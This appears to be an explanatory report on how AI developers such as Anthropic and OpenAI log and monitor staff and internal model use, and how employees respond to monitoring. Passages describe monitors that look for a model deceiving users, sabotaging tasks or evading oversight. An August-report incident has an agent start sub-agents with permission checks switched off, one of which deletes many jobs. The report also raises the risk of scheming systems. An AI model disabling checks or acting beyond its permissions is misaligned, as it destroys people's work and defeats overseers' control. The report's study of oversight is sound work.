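# How staff at AI developers respond when their own conduct can be audited

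## What does it mean for a tool to make staff conduct auditable?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), increasingly keep records of what their own employees do. In an ordinary case, a researcher at one of these companies asks an unreleased model a question while planning an experiment. The company's systems store her name, the question, the answer and the time. She knows as she types that a security analyst could read the entry next week, or a lawyer in two years, though most likely nobody ever will.

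Her question is more sensitive than an ordinary office search because of the model that answers it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Some staff may also work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters. An employee with that access could do a lot of harm, and a record of who asked for what is one way to detect misuse.

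### Recording, review and consequence

The stored entry is part of an audit trail, a record of who did what and when that someone else can check later. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, lists what an entry should generally contain, including the time, the user's ID, the program or command, and the result. Such an entry would show that the researcher queried the model at 14:06 and got a reply, but not what she asked. It would also reveal when she works and which systems she uses. A fuller log keeps the text as well, which exposes her half-finished ideas, the gaps in her knowledge and any private matter she mentioned. The added detail also helps the reviewer interpret what she did. In an example from NIST, a user issues a delete command, which means little until the reviewer learns that the file was itself a log.

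Keeping an audit trail is narrower than electronic monitoring, which is the use of technology to record and analyse what employees do at work. Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2018) count methods ranging from security cameras to GPS tracking as electronic monitoring. A supervisor who watches an unrecorded live camera feed is monitoring staff but leaves no audit trail.

An audit trail becomes an audit only when a person or another program reviews the entries the tool has stored. NIST warns that even the best-planned trail is "of limited value without timely review". Some organisations open the trail only after something has gone wrong. Others review it routinely, which on a large system requires software because entries accumulate faster than anyone can read them. This software removes harmless entries, looks for known patterns of attack, or flags unusual behaviour, such as a user who normally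 logs in at 9 a.m. logging in at 4:30 one day.

The review must also be able to lead to consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of why. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify her conduct, and a forum, such as a manager, a court or an audit office, which can question her and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which can be informal or even favourable, and which someone other than the forum may impose. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes a penalty, separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

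An audit trail influences conduct through recording, review and consequences. A log that nobody reads can still deter a researcher, but only while she believes somebody might read it. If reviews never have consequences, she will probably stop caring about them.

Bovens has in mind an actor who gives her own account of her conduct, but a log provides the facts without her, and she may be judged before anyone asks her to explain. A stored question about nerve agents looks much the same whether she was testing the model's safeguards or planning an attack, and often only she or her manager can supply the context.

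### Three kinds of control

Much of what AI developers do to keep their staff in check falls under insider-threat controls, logged model access or internal oversight. All three rely on records to different degrees.

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks, sabotages or misuses what they can reach. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts harm caused by complacency or accident. At an AI developer, the most obvious thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) places insiders among the most significant risks for theft of weights. Another fear is that an employee could corrupt the training of the next model or secretly sabotage safety research.

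Insider-threat controls include restricted access, approval by a second person, activity monitoring and investigation. Some work before the act and need no record. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, which makes theft by one person harder even if nobody reads a log afterwards. Others depend on watching what staff do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises how each individual uses their access.

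Logged model access is a record of each employee's use of the company's AI models, including unreleased ones. It is meant to detect misuse by people who are authorised to use the models, which an access list cannot stop. As NIST's handbook points out, an organisation cannot prevent users from using what it has authorised them to use, and can only examine what they did with it. The handbook gives the example of a personnel clerk who prints far more records than the average user and may be selling them. At an AI developer, the corresponding worry is an employee who may freely query a model with weak safety filters and uses it to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators whether they log all interactions and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns.

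Internal oversight means checks inside a company on whether staff and executives follow its safety rules and the law. It is meant to prevent the company, or a few of its leaders, from breaking commitments, for instance by deploying a model without a promised risk assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a designated officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions and receives reports of non-compliance. Staff can make these reports anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on them, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The records cover decisions more than keystrokes, and may well be about people senior to whoever reviews them.

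### What the record is for

A company can want the same entry for quite different reasons. One is to help people improve. This is called audit and feedback in medicine, where someone measures a professional's practice against a standard and gives her the result. The researcher might learn that she pastes confidential code into her prompts more often than her colleagues do. The result is then mainly for her, and the only consequence may be that she changes the habit.

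Using the record to catch misconduct requires a different reader, usually a security team, and heavier consequences, up to dismissal or prosecution. CISA's *Insider Threats Programs for the Critical Manufacturing Sector Implementation Guide* tasks insider threat programmes with deterring harm as well as detecting and mitigating it, and a record can deter staff only if they know about it.

Companies also keep records to prove compliance to outsiders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice are asked how they have used a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disclosures create a verifiable record that others can use to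 check a company's later claims. For that purpose the log has to be complete and credible, and the individual researcher hardly matters.

Finally, a developer can use the entry for purposes other than examining the researcher's conduct, although the entry still records that conduct. System logs have long also been used to allocate costs. A developer could use the researcher's queries to estimate how much of its research AI now does, or to train the next model.

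These purposes are hard to keep separate because they rely on the same stored text. Anthropic automatically monitors most internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code, to catch misbehaviour by the model, but it is hard to judge what the agent did without knowing what the employee asked it to do. Nothing technical prevents a company from using a log it built for feedback in a disciplinary hearing. Staff may therefore believe the record has a different purpose from the one the company intends, and their behaviour will depend on that belief.

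### How staff can respond

Responses fall into five broad types. One person can combine several of them.

| Response | What the person does | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Keeps working in the recorded system, with or without changing her conduct | Steady use of the system, few complaints, and no decline when someone checks the work independently |
| Open resistance | Objects where the employer can hear it, or refuses to take part | Petitions, refusals, grievances, lawsuits, press reports |
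| Gaming | Improves the recorded measure without improving what it stands for | The recorded measure improves while an independent one stays flat; results cluster just inside a threshold |
| Displacement | Moves the conduct to a place or channel that nobody records | Logged activity falls while use of private accounts, personal phones or face-to-face talk rises |
| Leaving | Resigns, transfers or turns down the job | More departures than in comparable teams without the record |

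Employers usually have little evidence besides the log, and the log alone often cannot show why the number of flagged prompts changed. Suppose a tool flags 40 of a team's prompts in January and 10 in June. The staff may have become more careful. They may also have learned which wording the filter misses, or taken their awkward questions to another company's model on a private account. Or the two people who wrote most of the flagged prompts may have quit. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence from outside the log, such as a hand check of unflagged prompts, an anonymous survey or exit interviews. The count can also rise when nobody behaves any worse, because a better detector finds more incidents.

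Open resistance is the easiest response to document, because people who object openly generally want others to notice. Press coverage probably makes it look more common than it is. Acceptance is harder to document, because silence may mean approval, indifference or fear of speaking up.

Two other terms describe how a record might make conduct worse. Counterproductive work behaviour is deliberate action against the employer's rules or interests, from loafing to theft. An employee who resents a record may retaliate this way without ever complaining openly. Crowding out happens when outside control weakens a person's own motive to behave well. For example, a researcher who handled dangerous material carefully because she cared about safety might become careful only in work that is logged.

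### When another profession is a fair comparison

Few studies observe the staff of AI developers directly. Charnock and colleagues stress that outsiders know little even about how these companies use their own models. Predictions about their staff therefore have to rely on evidence about other people whose work leaves a record: doctors under clinical audit, office workers under electronic monitoring, and employees in heavily regulated industries. How well a comparison holds depends mainly on the workers' bargaining power and technical skill, how rare the feared act is, and who reads the record.

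Bargaining power affects how people can respond. A call-centre worker whom the employer can replace within a week has reason to put up with recording she dislikes. A senior AI researcher with offers from two competitors can refuse or leave at little risk, so findings from call centres will tend to understate both resistance and resignations among researchers. This does not apply to everyone at an AI developer, since a contractor may have much the same access as an employee but far less bargaining power.

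Technical skill matters because some of the staff being logged built the logging system, or run the machines it depends on, and know which routes it doesn't record. Nurses rarely know their hospital's software that well. Skill makes gaming and displacement easier and can even let someone alter the log, which is why NIST recommends strict limits on access to logs and suggests storage that nobody can overwrite. Skill can also favour acceptance, because an engineer who can verify that the log holds only what the company promised has better grounds for trusting it.

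The rarity of the feared act may be the most awkward of these features. Doctors write prescriptions many times a day, so an auditor can calculate a rate, report it back and see whether it changes. Theft of model weights might never happen at a given company. In a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, one of them a thief, software that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else over a year would flag about 30 innocent people and probably the thief. Each flagged employee would have roughly a 3% chance of being guilty.

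Because thefts are rare, the control is also hard to evaluate. If thefts occur once a decade on average and a new measure halves the rate, the chance of a year without a theft rises from about 90% to about 95%. No single company could detect that change in its own history. Research on everyday conduct is therefore weak evidence of whether a control stops theft, though it can still be good evidence of how the other 2,999 employees will respond to it.

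The last feature is who reads the record. A doctor whose colleague shows her her own figures is in a different position from an employee whose prompts go to a security team, or an executive whose decisions go to a regulator. The reader largely determines which consequences are plausible and whether the person whose conduct is recorded can respond. Both matter for procedural fairness, which is whether people think an employer made and applied a rule fairly, with notice, a say and a way to appeal.

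Insider-threat controls are particularly hard to tell staff about. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe these controls to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a malicious insider. Yet NIST expects users to be less likely to get around security policy if they know that a log records their actions. A company can try to address both concerns by telling staff about the log but keeping secret what triggers an alert. Staff then have to trust whoever reads the log without knowing the criteria, which takes more trust than a clinical audit, where doctors know the standard in advance.

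## What do AI developers record about their own staff, and why?

Anthropic has published far more about how it monitors work inside the company than its competitors have. OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, but most of what outsiders know about its other records comes from the press. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed even less. After Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's longer list of records may therefore reflect its openness more than closer monitoring of its staff.

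### Anthropic

The strictest controls apply to the model weights. Under the security plan Anthropic published in October 2024, an employee who wanted access to the weights would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The security team would store its main logs in one place and watch for unusual access, partly by hand. It would also plant fake weights as bait, since nobody doing ordinary work should need to open them.

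That plan was not binding, but Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists several of the plan's measures as already in use, including approval by a second person and central logging that automatically flags anomalies. Only approved devices can sign in to systems that contain model weights, and staff devices run only approved software. The security team also monitors activity on servers and staff devices, mainly to find outside attackers and malicious insiders.

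Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers many of the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access.

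Staff leave a fuller record when they use the company's models. In February, an AI monitor covered more than 90% of employees who used the coding agent Claude Code, and checked at least 10% of the agent's edits and commands. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they used the agent on customer data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide.

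*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Anthropic's description of the two monitors it had by August. One reads only what the model wrote and, for the most common agent tools, checks every response in which the model reasoned at length. The other also reads the employee's prompts. It samples 25% of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools and, less consistently, 0.02% of everything else. It also checks anything the first monitor flagged. Researchers now read about 50 cases a week.

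The chance that a machine will read an employee's words depends on how she uses the model. If she directs a coding agent, her instructions have a fair chance of being read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, puts the share of agent text that reaches the prompt-reading monitor at roughly half. If she only asks questions, her words will probably go unread. Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use at all, but it still logs most of that traffic.

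Both monitors look for misconduct by the model, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or evading oversight. Separate automated systems screen for misuse in areas such as bioweapons development. In February, those systems covered much but not all of the internal traffic.

In an incident from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. A log could also have protected the employee by showing what she had and had not told the agent to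 do.

Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents by the end of August. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants complete, central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The planned system would therefore check employees' conduct on purpose, whereas the present agent monitors pick it up as a by-product of watching the models.

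All full-time Anthropic employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so they should know more than the public about what the company intends to record. Anthropic does not mention giving contractors access.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also recommends that, once AI is considerably more capable, companies across the industry have an internal usage policy backed by controls or monitoring that nobody, including the chief executive, could get around. This recommendation does not describe how Anthropic treats its own executives today.

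### OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including everything the employee types, whereas Anthropic's broadest monitor reads only the model's side.

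The OpenAI monitor checks for agent conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. An agent may break those rules on its own or because an employee told it to.

Most of the other evidence about OpenAI comes from news reports. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins) summarises a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had broadly tightened secrecy. OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners around its offices and limited how many employees could see sensitive work or enter rooms where colleagues might discuss it. The company called this "information tenting". It also blocked its computers from making unapproved connections to the internet.

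These measures mainly restrict access, but such measures also tend to produce records. A fingerprint reader can store who entered a room and when, and a request for an outside connection shows what an employee wanted to reach. OpenAI has not made public whether it keeps such records or for how long.

OpenAI also has an insider risk team, whose job is to keep details such as model weights from reaching outsiders. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* cites a report by the news site The Information that the company had dismissed some of the team's members. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* repeats another claim from The Information, that OpenAI's security team searches staff messages and document access to trace leaks.

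### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has disclosed that it has a team supervising individual access, but the best-known account of what draws attention to an employee at Google is a press investigation, *How Google Spies on Its Employees*, by Sarah Krouse of The Information. It covers Google as a whole and describes past practice, so it may not match what the company does now.

According to Krouse's sources, Google's security staff looked for leakers among people who seemed about to leave. They flagged employees who had looked up the cost of COBRA, the US scheme that lets people keep their employer's health insurance after leaving a job. They could also flag employees for drafting a resignation letter, opening an internal checklist for leavers, or taking a screenshot while an encrypted messaging app was running. They also took an interest in large transfers to USB drives and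 the use of outside storage services.

Copying thousands of files to a USB drive is a plausible step in a theft, but almost any employee might look up insurance costs before changing jobs or after a bad week. Monitoring for such searches may still be useful if people who take documents often do so on their way out, but nearly everyone it flags will be innocent. It also gives staff a reason to keep ordinary personal matters off company systems, so the security team would no longer see them.

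Meta records what employees do on their work computers, which led to an open dispute with them. It is unclear who would read a safety log at xAI. According to thezvi, Elon Musk, who leads the company, has said that it has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety.

### Why companies keep these records

Fear of theft explains most of the controls on weights and buildings. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, says OpenAI tightened its controls because it suspected that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had copied its models through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which an outsider can do through an ordinary account, so fingerprint scanners would not stop it. Wilkins suggests other motives that fit the measures better, including a $200 million defence contract and Meta's efforts to recruit OpenAI's researchers,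 some reportedly with nine-figure signing offers. Restricting access limits how much a researcher knows if she leaves for a competitor.

Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing a model's weights more attractive, because getting unrestricted use of the model by other means will become more expensive.

Companies need a different kind of record to investigate leaks to journalists or competitors. A leaked plan may be a single paragraph that someone remembers and repeats, so limits on large data transfers would not stop it. To trace the leak, a company has to find out who opened the document or discussed it, which involves checking messages, searches and screenshots. These records reveal much more about an employee's private life than a list of people who accessed the model weights, and they can also expose someone who reported wrongdoing.

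Misuse of unreleased models is another reason to keep logs. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and had used models outside their assigned work. The key had given access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of the tip.

In a larger gap on the same vendor platforms, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording which exchanges they would have flagged. The transcripts still existed, but nothing prompted anyone to open them.

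When Anthropic eventually searched the transcripts for the most dangerous content, an AI model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from people doing their jobs. The Next Web reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors the company had asked to try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The newest reason to keep records is the use of AI agents. A company that lets agents write its code and run its experiments needs to know whether they are doing what staff asked. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a developer could unknowingly hand its research to a "scheming" system, one that hides its real aims. The failures so far have been less dramatic, but some surfaced only during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused staff access to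 a model for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

An agent's log also shows what the person directing it delegates, how often they correct the agent and whether they approve its commands without reading them. AINews notes that OpenAI's monitoring lets the company see how employees use agents in complex work. Anthropic has already learned from its own staff that most of them let the agent make code changes without asking first. A manager might find such information useful in a performance review, though neither company gives that as a purpose.

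SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased system known as Model 2. As staff do more of their work through agents, a log kept for AI safety comes closer to being a complete record of their working day.

In an earlier essay, *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler reviewed public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and concluded that internal use was largely unmonitored. He advised readers to assume that a company lacked full visibility unless it specifically said otherwise. He wanted companies at least to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on worrying patterns. OpenAI now comes close to this for coding, and Anthropic has moved towards it, with known gaps.

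Cost and privacy may discourage companies from monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%, and some employees at Anthropic opted out. Companies also have reason not to describe their monitors in detail. Anthropic withheld its monitor's specific weaknesses partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

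### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law does not require any company to log its employees' activity.

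A developer could meet these duties without monitoring individuals much. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. Once a developer has written that it restricts and reviews access, it has good reason to keep evidence that it does.

The same law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic widened its reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate its safety policy.

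Comprehensive records can make it hard for employees to report concerns anonymously. If the company's software logs which pages an employee opens and what she types, it may capture her report as she writes it, so a cautious employee would probably use her own phone. SB 53 does not specifically bar the security team from seeing these logs, though using them to punish her could be unlawful retaliation.

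The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack and theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories to that chapter commit to guarding against insider threats. The suggested measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, a register of every device and location that stores them, and an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. The chapter also suggests reviewing access at least every six months and installing software that detects suspicious activity on company devices and networks. A company may choose other measures that achieve the same objectives. The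 code therefore encourages detailed records of access to weights and activity on devices, but gives much less reason to store every question an employee asks a model.

### Limits on monitoring employees

US law gives employers a lot of freedom to monitor staff on company systems. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally prohibits intercepting messages but allows it with consent, which an employer can get by having staff accept a monitoring policy when they join. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. California gives employees of larger companies the right to know what personal information their employer collects and to request a copy. Federal labour law protects most non-managerial employees when they discuss pay or working conditions with each other, and an employer that spies on those discussions can break the law.

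European employers need a stronger justification to monitor staff. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they must have a legal basis for monitoring, tell staff about it and collect no more data than the purpose requires. Employees' consent is rarely a sufficient basis, because they can seldom refuse their employer freely. Google DeepMind is based in London, where the UK's version of the GDPR applies.

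In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court asked whether he had known in advance how far the monitoring would go, and whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method. A ban on private use of the account did not by itself justify the monitoring.

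GDPR also restricts reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so an employer might not be able to use a log built to monitor AI agents as evidence in an employee's disciplinary hearing. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor conduct or performance. Anthropic might therefore need different rules for its planned records in different offices, even if the software is the same everywhere.

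In the table below, entries marked "company" are practices or plans that the developer has described itself, and those marked "press" are based on news reports.

| Control | Purpose | Who is recorded | Who reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and logging of access to weights (Anthropic; company) | Preventing theft | Staff who request or use access | The colleague who approves the request and the security team; alert rules not public |
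| Monitoring of servers and staff devices (Anthropic; company) | Catching outside attackers and malicious insiders | Users of company systems | Security team; retention period not public |
| Monitoring of internal AI use (Anthropic; company) | Catching misconduct by AI models | Most staff who use agents; exact gaps not public | AI models, then researchers, who read about 50 cases a week |
| "Eyes on everything" records (Anthropic; company, target 1 January 2027) | Detecting theft, sabotage and manipulated training | People and AI systems in critical development work | AI systems; human readers not public |
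| Monitoring of coding agents (OpenAI; company) | Catching conduct against the user's intent or company rules | Staff who use internal coding agents | An AI model, then human reviewers; use in discipline not public |
| Fingerprint entry and approval of outside connections (OpenAI; press, 2025) | Protecting secrets | Staff who enter controlled areas or request connections | Not public |
| Search of messages and document access (OpenAI; press) | Tracing leaks | Staff with access to the leaked material | Security team, with a version of ChatGPT |
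| Supervision of individual access (Google DeepMind; company, 2025) | Reducing insider risk | Staff with access | A dedicated team; its criteria not public |
| Flags on searches, screenshots and file transfers (Google; press, past practice) | Finding leakers | Staff who seem likely to leave or who move data | Corporate security; current practice not public |

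## Does being monitored make employees behave better?

On average, electronic monitoring does not make people work better, and it is associated with slightly more misconduct, but the effects vary widely. Restaurant servers stole less once software began reporting them by name to their managers, while people in an experiment cheated more after being told they would be monitored. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the monitoring would detect the specific misconduct a person is considering, and on how it affects their own reasons for behaving well.

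### The average effect

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It uses 233 results from 70 separate groups of people. Some of the studies were experiments that monitored only some participants. Others compared monitored workplaces with unmonitored ones, or asked employees how heavily their employer monitored them.

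| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring (r) | 95% confidence interval | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 | 3,258 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 | 8,194 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 | 9,497 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 | 2,815 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means two things hardly rise or fall together. A correlation of 0.1 is small. Its square is 0.01, so monitoring would account for about 1% of the variation in, say, stress. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 54% of those monitored would be more stressed than the company's typical employee, compared with 46% of the others. A manager wouldn't notice that difference in a team of ten. Siegel and colleagues still think a correlation this small matters, because many people are monitored for hours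 a day over many years.

The result for performance is close to zero, and its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out more than a tiny average gain.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. Attitudes were better where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent sets of studies.

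An earlier version of that work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), used 73 samples and separated monitoring by its stated purpose. Ravid and colleagues put loss prevention in the same category as performance appraisal, because employers use both to hold individuals to account. Monitoring in this category was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20). Monitoring for administration or safety was associated with very slightly better attitudes (0.05), though that figure comes from only three samples. If the pattern holds, an AI developer's staff might react quite differently to the same log depending on whether they think it exists to keep models safe or to catch leakers.

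Newer work has found similar averages. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed the field again and described the overall effect on performance as neutral, with small links to strain and worse job attitudes. He suggests the averages may be small because monitoring has opposing effects that cancel out.

It is less clear that employers can reduce the negative effects of monitoring by handling it well. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. Workers who were monitored more reported more stress, and the link was no weaker where they thought the monitoring was meant to help them, where their team leader consulted them, or where they had a strong works council. None of these made a detectable difference to satisfaction or engagement either.

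Who can see the data may matter more. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to react to imagined workplaces. According to FAU's *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' German university, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about evaluation and accepted the system less when managers had access to the data. People may react differently to a real system.

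Most of this research was done in settings very different from an AI laboratory. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, and many of the participants were students, clerical workers or call-centre staff. In one experiment undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Output in these tasks is easy to count, unlike output in research.

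Monitoring can raise performance on a narrow task. *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) reports that call-centre employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted 20 studies of performance, of which nine found an improvement, four a decline and seven no effect. They also list seven studies in which difficult tasks made the effect on performance worse. These counts don't reflect how large or reliable each study was, but they give some reason to expect even less benefit for people doing hard, open-ended work.

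The finding on stress probably carries over better. In the field studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16, while in laboratory studies it was zero. A short experiment doesn't affect anyone's salary or career, so it may miss much of what makes monitoring stressful.

Feedback did not help in their data. When the system told employees how they were doing, monitoring was associated with more stress (0.27) and much lower satisfaction (−0.31), although the satisfaction figure comes from only two groups. This is surprising, since clinical audit is supposed to improve doctors' work through feedback.

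### Which way the correlation runs

The correlation between monitoring and counterproductive work behaviour, 0.09, is the most relevant to insider threats, but it rests on little evidence. It comes from 11 groups, only one of which was in a laboratory study. The misconduct ranged from private web browsing at work to deliberate violations of company rules. Researchers measured it by asking employees about themselves or their coworkers, so the correlation is not merely a result of monitored workplaces catching more people.

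Comparing monitored and unmonitored workplaces can be misleading, because employers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave. Suppose 10% of workers at one warehouse steal, so the owner installs cameras and the share falls to 8%. At another warehouse, 4% steal and the owner sees no need for cameras. A researcher who compares the two afterwards will find that workers are twice as likely to steal at the warehouse with cameras, even though the cameras cut the share who steal there by a fifth.

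Resentment that monitoring did not cause could also produce the correlation, because an employee who already dislikes her employer may break more rules and pay more attention to how it watches her. Siegel and colleagues point out that nobody has studied how organisations decide to introduce monitoring, which makes it hard to say how much of the correlation these explanations account for.

The true correlation between monitoring and misconduct also varies widely between settings, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.16 around the average of 0.09. If that variation follows a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in nearly three settings out of ten.

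### Cheating under surveillance

An experiment can show whether monitoring causes misconduct or misconduct prompts monitoring, because the experimenter decides whom to monitor. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues argue in *Stripped of agency* (2023) that monitoring can cause misconduct. They present their evidence to managers in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022).

They first surveyed more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose, damage property and steal office equipment. On its own, the survey has the same weakness as the warehouse comparison.

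For the experiment, the researchers recruited another 200 employees to complete several tasks. Half were told beforehand that the researchers would monitor them electronically. All of them had a chance to cheat, and those who believed they were being monitored cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. On this account, people who would normally ask themselves whether an act is right start to leave that judgement to whoever is watching, and feel less to blame if nobody stops them.

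The participants' answers fit this explanation but do not prove it. Someone who has cheated has a motive to blame the supervisor, so the answers may partly be excuses. Siegel and colleagues favour a different explanation, that employees see monitoring as a sign of distrust and misbehave to get even.

An employee who wants revenge would presumably target the employer, whereas one who no longer feels responsible might also become careless about harm to colleagues or the public. The second possibility would be more worrying at an AI developer. The evidence from this experiment is consistent with either explanation.

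Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt they were treated fairly. This is useful to employers, but it does not show whether monitoring increases cheating by causing resentment or by weakening people's sense of responsibility, since fair treatment ought to counter both.

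It is unclear how far the experiment applies to a real job. The participants had no long relationship with the people monitoring them, and the researchers could not fire them from their actual jobs. An engineer with a high salary and unvested shares has more to lose. She may also care more about her employer's mission than the participants cared about their research tasks, so she has more motivation that monitoring could undermine.

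Siegel and colleagues included Thiel and colleagues' data in their pooled analysis, so the experiment and the correlation of 0.09 are not fully independent evidence.

### Software that named the thief

The best evidence that monitoring can stop serious misconduct comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants, from five American chains, that installed software called Restaurant Guard. A server can steal by taking a customer's cash, then cancelling the sale in the till system. The software searched the till data for cases too blatant for a server to defend and identified the employees to managers in a weekly report.

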